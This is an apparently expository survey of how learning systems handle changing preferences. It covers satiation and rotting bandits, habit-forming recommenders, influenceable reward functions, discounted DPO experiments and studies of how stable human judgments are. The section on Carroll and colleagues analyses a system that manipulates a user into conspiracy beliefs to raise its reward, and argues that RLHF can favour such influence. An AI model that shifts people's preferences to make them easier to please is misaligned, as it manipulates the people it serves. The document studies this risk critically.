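Suppose a learner chooses between two options, with γ = λ = 0.5. Option A gives a reward of 1 when fresh, and option B gives 0.6. If the learner shows A every time, its reward falls from 1 to 0.75, then 0.625, and so on toward 0.5. The table gives long-run average rewards for some repeating patterns.

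| Pattern | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| B only | 0.100 |
| A only | 0.500 |
| A, B | 0.633 |
| A, A, A, B | 0.633 |
| A, A, B | 0.652 |

A greedy learner that knows the current rewards settles into the cycle A, A, A, B. It waits until A has fallen below B, although resting A one round earlier would earn more. Leqi and colleagues give a similar case in which a greedy learner never rests the better option in time. If all options have the same b, γ and λ, however, greedy choice rotates through them, which Leqi and colleagues prove is optimal.

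The best fixed option is too weak a benchmark here. A learner that always shows A has no policy regret against fixed options, but over 10,000 rounds it earns about 1,500 less reward than one that repeats the pattern A, A, B. Research on satiation therefore compares the learner with the best sequence of choices.

Satiation reduces the reward lost to exploration. After a long run of A, showing A again earns 0.5. Skipping A once gives up that 0.5 but raises A's later rewards by 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and so on, or 0.5 in total. Testing a worthless option therefore loses nothing in the long run, whereas it would lose 0.5 if A's reward were constant at 0.5. Testing B once brings a gain of 0.6.

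But one test is a poor guide to an option's value in regular use. B earns 0.6 the first time and only 0.1 per round if the learner shows nothing else. The algorithm of Leqi and colleagues therefore spends about T^(2/3) rounds showing each option many times in a row, estimates b, γ and λ for each, and then plans blocks of w rounds. With two options and 10,000 rounds, it would start by showing each about 230 times in a row. Its regret is at most of order √K · T^(2/3) · log T. The benchmark starts each block with the satiation that the learner has already caused, so this regret doesn't include reward lost to satiation from earlier blocks.

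*Rotting Bandits*, by Levine, Crammer and Mannor (2017), studies options whose rewards can only fall as the learner shows them more often, and don't recover with rest. A learner that knew the current rewards would do best by always showing the option with the highest one. In one of the paper's simulations, option 1 always earns 0.5, while option 2 earns 1 for its first 7,500 showings and 0.4 after that. A learner that averages all its data would respond to this fall too slowly, like ordinary UCB in the simulation by Garivier and Moulines. Ignoring confidence margins, it would keep showing option 2 until the run ended after 30,000 rounds, and earn about 2,250 less reward than if it had switched to option 1 at the drop.

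Levine and colleagues average only the latest results for each option, which keeps regret to order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. In one simulation, their algorithm beat ordinary, discounted and sliding-window UCB in all 100 runs. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) argues that decaying rewards need not make learning harder than fixed rewards do.

The learner's window covers each option's most recent showings rather than the most recent rounds, so the results for a rejected option never expire. This is safe in this model because an option can't improve while nobody sees it. If preferences drifted for reasons outside the system, the same learner could permanently miss an improvement in an option it had rejected.

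A fall in the favorite's score can call for three responses. If raters' preferences have changed for reasons unrelated to the system, the learner should retest everything. If raters are temporarily tired of the favorite, the learner should stop showing it for a while, then bring it back. If they have permanently lost interest in it, the learner should move on and needn't keep rechecking options it has already measured well. A change detector that uses only scores can't distinguish these cases. Showing the favorite to new raters would help. If they like it as much as the first raters once did, repetition probably caused the fall.

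### Recommendations that form habits

Repetition can also strengthen a preference. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) studies a system that shows a person k of n items in each round. The person picks one with probability proportional to its score, and the scores depend on how often the person has picked each item before. The system earns a reward for each pick, such as ad revenue, and the reward for a given item can change arbitrarily between rounds.

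Even a system that knows exactly how the scores respond can't guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, against the best fixed way of drawing menus. In the proof, a strategy earns high rewards late in the run only if the system follows it from the start. By the time the system can tell from the rewards which strategy was best, the person's habits may keep that strategy from working.

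Agarwal and Brown restrict the benchmark to mixes of picks that the system could bring about whatever the person has picked before. Suppose each menu shows two of three items. After many picks of item A, its score is 1 and the other two items score 0.25 each. After few picks of A, it scores 0.25 and the others score 1 each. If every menu includes A, the person picks it 80% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second. A can therefore make up at most 20% of the picks in the benchmark.

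Agarwal and Brown's algorithm has regret of order T^(3/4) against such mixes, up to logarithmic factors. The proof requires that every item keep a minimum score and that the system can learn the scores for all histories from a small range of histories. If the minimum score is high enough, the benchmark includes close approximations to all sufficiently even mixes. Agarwal and Brown see this as an argument for varied recommendations, because narrow ones can create habits that are hard to reverse. However, the guarantee covers only the system's reward and doesn't show whether the person is better off.

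A second paper, *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2023), covers the case where the influence of old picks fades. If the person's memory is long but covers a shrinking share of the run as T grows, and scores rise roughly in proportion to familiarity, the system can keep regret growing more slowly than T against almost any mix of items. Fading memory makes mistakes reversible, much as bounded memory does for policy regret. It also lets the system steer the person toward almost any high-reward mix, and such steering counts as success under the theorem.

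When memory is so short that only a few recent picks affect preferences, there are preference models for which every algorithm's regret grows faster than any polynomial in the number of items. This holds even with fixed rewards and against the restricted benchmark.

### Which preferences should judge the system

Policy regret accounts for the preferences that each course of action would produce, but it is calculated from the scores people give once they hold those preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whether a system should be judged by those scores.

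"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" introduces the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), which adds a cognitive state θ to the usual state s of the world. θ covers the person's preferences, beliefs and moods. An action a can affect both states, and P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that they become s′ and θ′. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′). If no policy is best under every θ that the person could come to have, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", meaning that the rewards alone don't determine what the system should do.

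In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100. The first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further showings at +100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original views. Suppose both versions of Bob rate doing nothing at 0. If each step is scored by Bob's rating at the time, showing him conspiracy theories at all ten steps earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800.

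Policy regret gave the right answer for clickbait, but here it favors manipulation. A system that leaves Bob alone has policy regret of 800 and static regret of zero. Mini-batches make manipulation more likely. A learner that tests conspiracy theories for one step earns −100 and would probably drop them, but one that tests them for ten steps averages +80 and would adopt them.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose evaluation counts. The table applies their formulas to Bob's ten steps.

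| Objective | What judges each step | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Preferences at that step | Influence him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Preferences at the end | Influence him | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Preferences at the start | Do nothing | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | Preferences he would have had without the system | Do nothing | Gives no credit for improving on them |
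| Constrained real-time | Current preferences, which the system may not alter | Do nothing | Rules out helpful influence |
| Myopic | Current preferences, one step ahead | Do nothing | Misses later harm |
| Privileged | One set chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Someone must choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | Do nothing | Often allows only inaction |

The paper's own proposal is ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy qualifies only if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the qualifying policies, the system picks one that no other improves on for some versions of the person without being worse for others. Helping Bob with his taxes would qualify if both versions of him wanted it.

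Existing methods resemble several of these objectives. Carroll and colleagues match click-trained recommenders to the real-time reward objective. They match standard RLHF to final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. By the same reasoning, a learner that forgets old labels optimizes for current preferences, and one that never updates its first reward model optimizes for initial ones. Periodic retraining doesn't remove the problem, because Bob, once influenced, would ask for more of the same.

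Changing the planning horizon doesn't solve the problem either. A system that plans one step ahead would leave Bob alone but choose clickbait. One that plans far ahead would avoid clickbait but convert Bob, because influencing him yields the same total reward as leaving him alone after two steps and more from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for tasks with two possible sets of preferences, no randomness and a change that can't be reversed. If people's average long-run ratings would be higher after the change than they could be without it, maximizing real-time reward over a long enough horizon leads the system to cause the change.

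### Does the argument hold?

Five of the eight objectives leave Bob alone, which is what most people would want, so the case against those five rests on other examples. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, a system optimizing either initial reward or myopic reward keeps him one. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. Under both initial reward and natural shifts, the system pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he then rates every step at −10.

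The objectives that guard against this are too cautious in other cases. Suppose the example involved piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, for a child who dislikes them at first, comes to love them, and loses interest again if they stop. With the same numbers, every objective would give the same answer as before, but many people would now approve of the influence. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD rule out the lessons, while real-time reward favors them. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with other stories. It is the strongest part of their argument because it applies to any rule that depends only on the numbers, including rules not on their list.

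Their broader conclusion is more tentative. They compare eight objectives but don't prove that no acceptable one exists. Their examples show that failures are possible but don't show how often failures would occur with real people. They also assume that the system knows how each action would change the person, which they argue strengthens their case because the difficulty remains even with full knowledge.

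One possible solution is to let people judge changes in their own preferences. In a DR-MDP, Bob can rate conspiracy theories but can't separately object to becoming someone who likes them. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding preferences about preferences. This could distinguish Bob from a child who wants to become a musician, though a system could influence those preferences too.

The cautious objectives measure influence against what would have happened without the system, so they also need a definition of doing nothing. This is easier to define for a recommendation that a site could withhold than for an assistant that someone consults every day. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and advise more caution where the comparison is hard to make. They don't conclude that systems should never influence people, since tutoring and therapy would then lose their purpose. A developer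 would have to decide which changes are acceptable before choosing a benchmark, because that decision can't be derived from a regret bound.

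## Experiments with language models trained on simulated preference drift

At the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Son and colleagues presented non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO), which gives older labels less weight during training. They tested this form of forgetting on a language model, using datasets they built so that the preferred answers change over time. The method aims to match the preferences people hold at the end of the data. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, Son and colleagues place it closest to privileged reward, because it treats present preferences as the ones that count, and to initial reward, because people will keep using the model after those preferences have aged.

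### Weighting each label by its age

NS-DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model with rewards that can change at each time step t, as in the drifting reward models described earlier. A step could be a day or a month, and it can contain many labels. The data cover steps 1 to T − 1, and the developer wants a model for step T. The loss is the DPO loss with a weight on each label:

−Σ γ^(T−t−1) · log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)]).

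Labels from the latest step have a weight of 1. With γ = 0.95, labels from ten steps earlier have a weight of 0.60 and labels from fifty steps earlier have a weight of 0.08. With γ = 1, the method is ordinary DPO. The developer needs the date of each label and one extra setting, and training takes no more computation than DPO.

### A bound for the final step

Regret has a narrower meaning here than in the bandit results. It is the gap in average reward at step T between the trained model and the model that is best for the KL-penalized objective at that step, so it doesn't add up losses over time. The theory covers models that give each response a probability proportional to exp(θ · φ(x, y)), with d fixed features. If V is the total change in the best θ and n is the number of labels, the May 2025 preprint by Son and colleagues gives a regret of order

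d · V^(1/2) · n^(−1/4), for γ = 1 − √(V/(dT)),

up to logarithmic factors. The usual rate for fixed preferences is n^(−1/2).

In the synthetic task, d is 8, T is about 100 and θ travels a distance of about 3.14. The formula gives γ ≈ 0.94, which corresponds to a memory of about 16 steps. Leaving out constants, the bound for the task's 2,000 labels is 2.1 times the highest possible reward, so it guarantees nothing. The bound would fall to the highest possible reward at about 40,000 labels, and each further halving would take 16 times as many labels.

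The theorem applies only if the developer knows V, every step contains a minimum number of labels, and the reference model's responses vary in every direction of feature space. It doesn't apply, for example, if the reference model never varies the amount of detail in its answers. The bound grows with √κ, where κ is the largest variance that any allowed model produces in some direction, divided by the smallest variance that the reference model produces. If those variances are 1 and 0.01, the bound is ten times what it would be if they were equal.

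Coverage matters just as much when preferences are fixed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that a learner limited to comparisons of the starting model's responses needs on the order of C/ε² labels to reach an error of ε, where C measures how badly those responses cover the good ones. A learner that collects new comparisons from its current model can reach the same error with about C · log(1/ε) labels. For ε = 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000 and log(1/ε) is about 4.6. Like the first learner, NS-DPO uses only comparisons of the starting model's responses.

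The theorem also can't hold for every history that its assumptions allow, which is a more basic problem. Suppose preferences stay the same until step T − 1 and reverse at step T. V is then a fixed number, so the bound shrinks toward zero as labels accumulate. But no label was given after the reversal, so the trained model will favor the wrong responses however many labels it has. The bound is more plausible when the change is spread evenly over the whole period. It also resembles the discounted bandit results, where a total regret of order T^(3/4) over T rounds averages to order T^(−1/4) per round. But a developer who trains one model at one moment may do worse than that average.

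### Sixteen options and a rotating preference

The synthetic task has 16 options, prompts made of four random numbers, and 20 labels in each of 100 steps. The weights θ stay fixed for the first 33 steps, rotate by a quarter turn over the next 33, and then stay fixed again. Son and colleagues measured reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model's implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), is higher for the response preferred at step 101. They averaged over ten runs.

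DPO did worst. NS-DPO kept its accuracy above 80% for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97, but behaved more like DPO as γ approached 1. A sliding-window version of DPO was about as accurate as NS-DPO when its window was 33 steps, the length of the final stable period. Longer windows included conflicting labels and did worse, while a ten-step window reached about the same final accuracy but trained more slowly.

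The recommended γ of 0.94 is within the range that worked, but so is 0.5, which gives a memory of two steps, or 40 labels. We therefore can't judge the formula for γ from this experiment. The target was also unusually simple. Once the rotation is complete, the features that still matter favor the lower-numbered option for every prompt. A short memory would probably hurt performance more on a task with closer and more varied preferences.

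### Opinions that move from one country to another

Son and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and compared NS-DPO with DPO and a related method, IPO, neither of which uses dates.

One dataset starts from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions on world affairs with the share of respondents in each country who chose each answer. Son and colleagues turned these shares into pairwise preferences. For example, if 60% of a country's respondents chose answer A and 20% chose answer B, A is preferred in 75% of comparisons. The first 33 steps use preferences from the United States, the last 33 use those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, and the steps in between gradually blend the two. They kept only answers whose probabilities differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries, and tested on questions that were not in the training data.

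NS-DPO's accuracy was above 60% for all three target countries, while the methods that ignore dates got about 55%. The paper's text reports a gap of nearly ten points. Either way, NS-DPO was far from reliable. Some of the shortfall may be unavoidable, because a label drawn from a 55–45 preference is hard to predict even with the exact probabilities.

Son and colleagues also tried adding the time step to each prompt without changing the DPO loss, so that the model could learn how answers depend on the time step. This barely helped, probably because step 101 never occurs in training and the model would have to extrapolate a trend from earlier steps.

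The answers in this dataset come from real people, and the simulation gradually replaces American raters with German ones. Nobody in the dataset changed their mind, so the simulated change is closer to turnover among raters.

### Switching the source of the labels

In the other two datasets, reward models rather than people supplied the changing preference labels, and the drift is a switch from one reward model to another.

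The first takes its prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. One reward model, PairRM, labeled the pairs before the change, and another, ArmoRM, labeled those after it. The 10,000 training pairs were spread at random over 100 steps, with the change at step 51, 66 or 81. Son and colleagues also varied the share of pairs on which the two reward models disagree, from 50% to 100%, and set γ to 0.95.

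The table shows how much this γ should help by comparing the proportion of labels that contradict current preferences, calculated first with DPO's weighting and then with NS-DPO's.

| Change at step | 70% of pairs affected: DPO | 70% affected: NS-DPO | All pairs affected: DPO | All affected: NS-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 35% | 5% | 50% | 7% |
| 66 | 46% | 11% | 65% | 16% |
| 81 | 56% | 25% | 80% | 35% |

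DPO generally got worse as more pairs were affected, and it fell further behind NS-DPO as the change came closer to the present. In the hardest cases across the two reward-model datasets, the gap was as much as 20 percentage points. NS-DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback stayed above 50%, but guessing would achieve 50%, so part of a large gap comes from DPO having learned the old preferences.

Son and colleagues found that NS-DPO and DPO performed about equally well when the two reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer. This makes sense for the two earlier change points, because most labels were still correct. It is harder to explain for a change at step 81, because 56% of labels were then wrong. A real change in taste would probably affect far fewer than 70% of comparisons, so these results suggest that discounting might make no visible difference to overall accuracy. However, overall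 accuracy could also hide a failure on the few pairs where preferences had changed.

NS-DPO also matched DPO on a version of UltraFeedback with no drift, even though with γ = 0.95 it relies mainly on the latest 2,000 or so of the 10,000 labels. Son and colleagues conclude that NS-DPO does no harm when drift is negligible, but that seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one dataset and one γ. Discounting makes estimates noisier, which matters most when preferences are close, as in the earlier example of a 52–48 split.

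The value 0.95 doesn't appear to come from the theorem. With 4,096 features, 100 steps and V = 10, the formula gives γ = 0.995, a memory of about 200 steps, twice as long as the data. The formula gives 0.95 only if V is about 1,000.

The second dataset has 15,000 training pairs from a collection of prompts meant to test harmlessness. Both sets of labels come from ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately. The labels follow its helpfulness score before the change and its safety score afterward. The two scores often favor different answers when someone asks for help with a crime, because the more helpful answer gives the instructions. NS-DPO did better than DPO and IPO when 70%, 80% or 90% of the pairs were affected by the change, and its lead grew as the change moved closer to the present.

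But in this experiment, the researchers set γ from the true change point c:

γ = 1 − log(100)/(100 − c).

For a change at step 81, this gives γ ≈ 0.76, a memory of about four steps, so labels from just before the change have only 0.4% of the weight of the newest ones. NS-DPO in effect restarts at the right moment because γ was set using the known time of the change. A developer with real labels would have to estimate that time, so NS-DPO's lead in this experiment is best read as what it could achieve when the time is known.

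When the same switch was gradual, NS-DPO led by more than ten points, although the size of the lead depended on γ. The printed formula for the gradual labels swaps its two weights. Taken literally, it makes the reward jump from helpfulness to safety at step 33, drift back to helpfulness, and jump to safety again at step 66. This is probably a misprint, but if the code matches the formula, the experiment contained two sudden changes as well as a gradual one.

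### Ranking pairs and writing answers

Reward accuracy measures whether a model ranks two given responses correctly. A model can be good at ranking responses but bad at writing them, or the reverse, and Son and colleagues didn't have people or other models judge the responses that the fine-tuned models write.

One reason is the reference model, which Son and colleagues first trained on the preferred responses in the dataset, as is usual for DPO, apparently without discounting the old ones. Suppose this makes the reference model nine times as likely to write A as B, because most of the old labels favored A. NS-DPO then learns that raters now prefer B, with a reward difference of 0.1. With β = 0.1, as in these experiments, B becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to A. The implied reward ranks B higher, which counts as a success in the accuracy figures, but the model still writes A 77% of the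 time. A developer who discounts old labels in the DPO loss should probably also discount them when training the reference model.

The experiments also left out exploration. The researchers assigned pairs to time steps at random or used the same questions throughout, so there were plenty of new labels on every kind of response after a change. Labels collected from a model in use may not cover every kind of response. In the earlier example of a 70–30 preference with β = 0.1, only one pair in 2,400 contained both responses. At 100 labels per step, with γ = 0.95, NS-DPO's memory of 20 steps would hold fewer than one such pair on average, so weighting recent labels more heavily would do little good.

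Son and colleagues say that NS-DPO could be extended to data that arrive over time, but they leave this to future work. Such an extension would still need a rule for choosing which responses to compare.

### Keeping old preferences or letting them go

Discounting labels by age assumes that the newer of two conflicting labels is right. Research on continual preference learning starts from nearly the opposite concern, that training on new preferences will make a model lose old ones that are still valid. Two early methods, CPPO and COPR, try to add new preferences while retaining earlier ones. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) applies DPO to several objectives in sequence and examines whether later training always degrades earlier learning, or whether this depends on how the objectives are related.

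Both concerns can apply to the same dataset. Suppose raters judged medical answers in January and poems in June. If their standards for medical answers haven't changed, the January labels are as useful as new ones, but NS-DPO would discount them anyway. With monthly steps and γ = 0.95, the discount would be small, but with daily steps the January labels would have a weight of less than 0.001 by June. A developer could instead measure each label's age from the newest label on the same topic, so that old labels keep their weight until newer ones arrive. But if raters' standards changed after they stopped judging a topic, the developer would not detect the change.

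Another approach is to prepare a model for preference changes without tracking them. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) addresses preferences that differ between regions and groups or shift with cultural trends. In general, distributionally robust training minimizes the worst loss over all data distributions within some distance of the training data. It doesn't require timestamps, and it can help before anyone has collected labels that reflect the change. But it covers only limited changes. If response A won 70% of the training comparisons and the developer allows for a shift of ten points, training covers a drop to 60% but not a reversal to 30%. If the developer allowed for a reversal, training would no longer favor either response.

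### Adapting without retraining

A reward model could also take a few recent judgments as part of its input and adjust its predictions immediately, without retraining. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) study this idea in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, mainly for people whose preferences were not in the training data. It could also handle drift, because replacing old examples in the input with newer ones works like a sliding window.

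Sun and colleagues' theory uses a very simple version of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. It has a single layer of linear attention. Its input is the feature difference z for each pair in a person's examples, with a label of +1 or −1. To estimate the person's weights θ, it averages label × z over the examples and multiplies the result by a matrix it learned in training. Sun and colleagues prove that for some people the predicted probabilities stay wrong even with unlimited examples and perfect training.

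This happens because yes-or-no labels compress strong preferences. Suppose responses differ in a single feature, by one unit in each pair, and labels are coded as +1 or −1. A person with a weight of 0.85 prefers the response with more of the feature 70% of the time, so the average label is 0.4. A person with a weight of 4 prefers it 98.2% of the time, so the average is 0.96. A model that learned from people like the first would multiply the average label by about 2.1 to estimate the weight. For the second person, it would estimate a weight of about 2.0 and predict 89% instead of 98.2%.

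Sun and colleagues conclude much more broadly that adapting to unseen people from binary labels alone is "fundamentally impossible", even for expressive transformers. The theorem doesn't support this. In the example, each weight gives a different average label, so one can recover the weight by inverting the logistic curve instead of multiplying by a constant. More generally, if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the comparisons cover every feature, ordinary logistic regression recovers θ from enough binary labels. The limit applies to a model with one linear layer, and a deeper network might well learn the inversion.

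Their remedy is to record how long each person takes to answer. In their psychological models, people accumulate evidence until it reaches a threshold, so they decide faster when their preference is strong. In the simplest of these models, with time in suitable units, the person with a weight of 0.85 takes 0.94 on average and the person with a weight of 4 takes 0.48. Dividing the average label by the average time gives 0.42 and 2.0, and doubling these recovers both weights. A linear layer can do this, and Sun and colleagues prove that using response times removes the bias. They also report substantial improvements on synthetic data and real human decisions.

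Response times could be more useful for detecting drift than the impossibility claim suggests. When a weight falls from 4 to 3, the win rate hardly changes, as the earlier example showed, but the average response time in this model rises by about 25%. A developer who logs response times might notice the change sooner. But raters take longer to read long answers and slow down when they are tired or distracted, so response times for a language model's answers would be far noisier than in this model.

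In-context adaptation doesn't remove the trade-off between stale labels and noise, because the developer still has to decide how many recent judgments to include.

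## Studies that ask the same people again

Experiments with simulated drift can't show how fast people's preferences really change. To measure that, researchers can give someone the same choice on several occasions and see whether the answer changes. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did this with more than 400 people, who decided which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney.

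### Kidney decisions in up to five sessions

The patients differed in up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Six comparisons came up twice in every session. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients to make these repeats harder to recognize.

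The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 of them completed all five. People who drop out or fail attention checks probably answer less consistently, so the study may understate the noise in ordinary survey answers.

In two of the six repeated comparisons, seven of the eight features favored the same patient. The other four comparisons were harder. In one, patient A had waited seven years and patient B three, but B had two dependent children and a lower risk of rejecting the kidney.

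For each repeated comparison, the researchers measured how often a person departed from their own most common answer. The average rate ranged from 6% to 20% across comparisons and was lower for the two easy ones.

These rates make people look more consistent than they were. Someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from their most frequent answer only about 34% of the time over six showings and 38% over ten, because chance alone makes one answer more frequent. If someone chooses patient A 80% of the time, two of their answers will differ 32% of the time.

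### Separating noise from drift

The two showings in each session measure noise, because a preference is unlikely to change within 22 minutes. If answers from different sessions conflict more often than answers from the same session, something has changed between the sessions.

Suppose a person chooses patient A with probability p in one session and q in another. Two answers from different sessions then conflict with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), while two answers from the same session conflict with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the two same-session rates from the between-session rate leaves

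(p − q)².

Suppose a person comparing two options independently picks the first with probability p each time they are asked in one session, and with probability q in a later session. Answers from different sessions then conflict more often than answers from the same session, on average, by (p − q)². If the preference stays the same, this difference is zero, however noisy the answers are. If p is 80% and q is 50%, same-session answers conflict 41% of the time on average and between-session answers 50% of the time, a difference of nine percentage points, or 0.3 squared.

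Small changes are hard to detect because the shift is squared, so a ten-point shift adds only one percentage point of disagreement. The 404 participants gave roughly 10,000 same-session pairs of answers, enough to measure the same-session rate to within about one point. But Keswani and colleagues pool all repeats, so their 6–20% combines noise and drift in unknown proportions.

People who remember their earlier answer may repeat it, which lowers disagreement within a session and makes noise between sessions look like drift. A tired person may also answer differently for a whole session and return to normal by the next. Such moods add about as much disagreement between sessions two days apart as between sessions eight days apart, whereas steady drift adds more as the gap grows. A study therefore needs several sessions as well as repeats within each one.

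### What a wrong diagnosis costs

This example uses hypothetical numbers. Suppose raters have compared responses A and B 2,000 times and preferred A 55% of the time. Over the next 2,000 comparisons, the preference for A either stays at 55% or drops immediately to 45%. One learner mistakes noise for drift and uses only the latest 100 labels, while another mistakes drift for noise and averages all the labels. The table shows the average number of those next 2,000 rounds in which each learner favors the wrong response.

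| What happens | Latest 100 labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|
| Preference stays at 55% | 320 | 0 |
| Preference drops to 45% | 350 | 1,800 |

The learner with the short memory forgets too much and is wrong about 16% of the time even when nothing changes, while the one that averages everything adapts too slowly.

In this example, the ten-point drop adds only one point of disagreement between repeats. If all raters moved in the same direction and kept judging the same pair, a developer could spot the change more easily from the share who prefer A than from repeats. Repeats are more useful when raters move in different directions, or when the responses being compared keep changing and there is no single share to follow.

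### Did the participants' preferences drift?

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. The predictions matched less when the sessions were further apart, as they would if preferences drifted. But the rank correlation between agreement and the time gap was only −0.12, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. They also pooled everyone's sessions, and the longest gaps come mostly from people who kept returning, so differences between people could explain part of the trend.

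The researchers argue that the changed answers are not just random noise, partly because people changed their answers more often in difficult comparisons. However, a Bradley–Terry rater with fixed preferences would do the same. Two answers from such a rater to the same comparison conflict 42% of the time when the reward difference is 0.85 and about 3.5% of the time when it is 4.

To see how instability affects AI models, Keswani and colleagues compared 153 people who were below the median on both consistency measures with 147 who were above it on both. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on everyone's answers, the gap was five points. Some gap is inevitable, because no model can predict random errors. Differences in attendance may also contribute. The printed formula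 adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions, so people who attended fewer sessions would count as less stable unless the researchers adjusted for this. Those people also supplied fewer answers for training.

The best evidence of drift is that predictions became less accurate over time. According to a regression in the paper's appendix, the error of a network trained on the first session rose over the four later sessions by about four percentage points for the unstable group and about two for the stable one. Participants could have produced the same rise by growing careless. Training a network on the last session and predicting the earlier ones would help to distinguish drift from carelessness, because the error would again grow with distance in time if preferences had drifted, but shrink if participants had grown careless.

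People who answered the repeated comparisons consistently also came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, in which case a developer should trust their earlier answers more. Or they may have worked out what they cared about by making the decisions, in which case their later answers are better. Discounting old labels makes sense only if the second explanation is right.

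### A smaller study and its benchmark

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had earlier asked people to make the same kind of decision in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analyzed answers from 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another. In the larger experiment, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed about the patients, and 86% to 88% of the time when opinions were divided. Of the 52 people, 47 changed their answer to a repeated comparison at least once.

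Boerstler and colleagues also compared models fitted to the same person's answers from separate sessions. In the larger experiment, two such models made the same prediction about 80% of the time. For a simulated participant who always followed one fixed rule, they agreed 89% of the time, so about 11% disagreement comes from fitting models to so few answers. The researchers take the remaining gap as evidence that people changed how they decided, but random errors also make session models differ, and the simulated participant made none. A fairer benchmark would be a simulated participant with a fixed rule and as much noise as real people show within a session.

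In both studies, people were least consistent on close calls. In one comparison in the Boerstler study, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they did not. Boerstler and colleagues point out that answers to difficult comparisons reveal the most about where a person draws the line but are also the least stable. A learner that seeks out close calls could therefore mistake ordinary wavering for drift. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) advises developers to consider how much people's preferences and answers are likely to vary before letting a learner choose its own questions.

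### Repeated judgments of chatbot answers

There is less evidence on repeated judgments of language model answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged some of the pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 pairs, or 68%. The rate was 74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones, though with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance.

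If people chose one option with a fixed probability of 80%, their two answers would agree 68% of the time, so a 68% agreement rate is possible without any drift. Since nobody repeated a judgment on the same day, we can't tell from the test how much of the disagreement was noise.

Because of this result, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on strong preferences. That should reduce noise, but it also removes the close pairs, where a small drift would reverse people's preferences first.

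People may be more consistent when they describe responses than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair again later, in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. But this test is lenient, because a one-point move on the five-point preference scale of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would turn "slightly better" into "about the same".

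*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for repeats in PRISM, an existing dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. In 683 cases, one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of these the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

In 44 of the cases with large differences, the prompt and reply were exactly the same. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as "non-attitudes", answers from people who have no real preference but must say something. This doesn't show how common non-attitudes are, because the 44 cases exclude all consistent answers and the researchers relied on their own reading of the content to classify them.

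Non-attitudes can make answers look unstable over any period. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Converse, in which people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to the answers they gave months later. Low agreement over a long gap therefore does not by itself establish drift.

Inconsistent raters may also give higher or lower ratings on average. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Turnover among raters could therefore lower average harm scores even if no rater's views changed.

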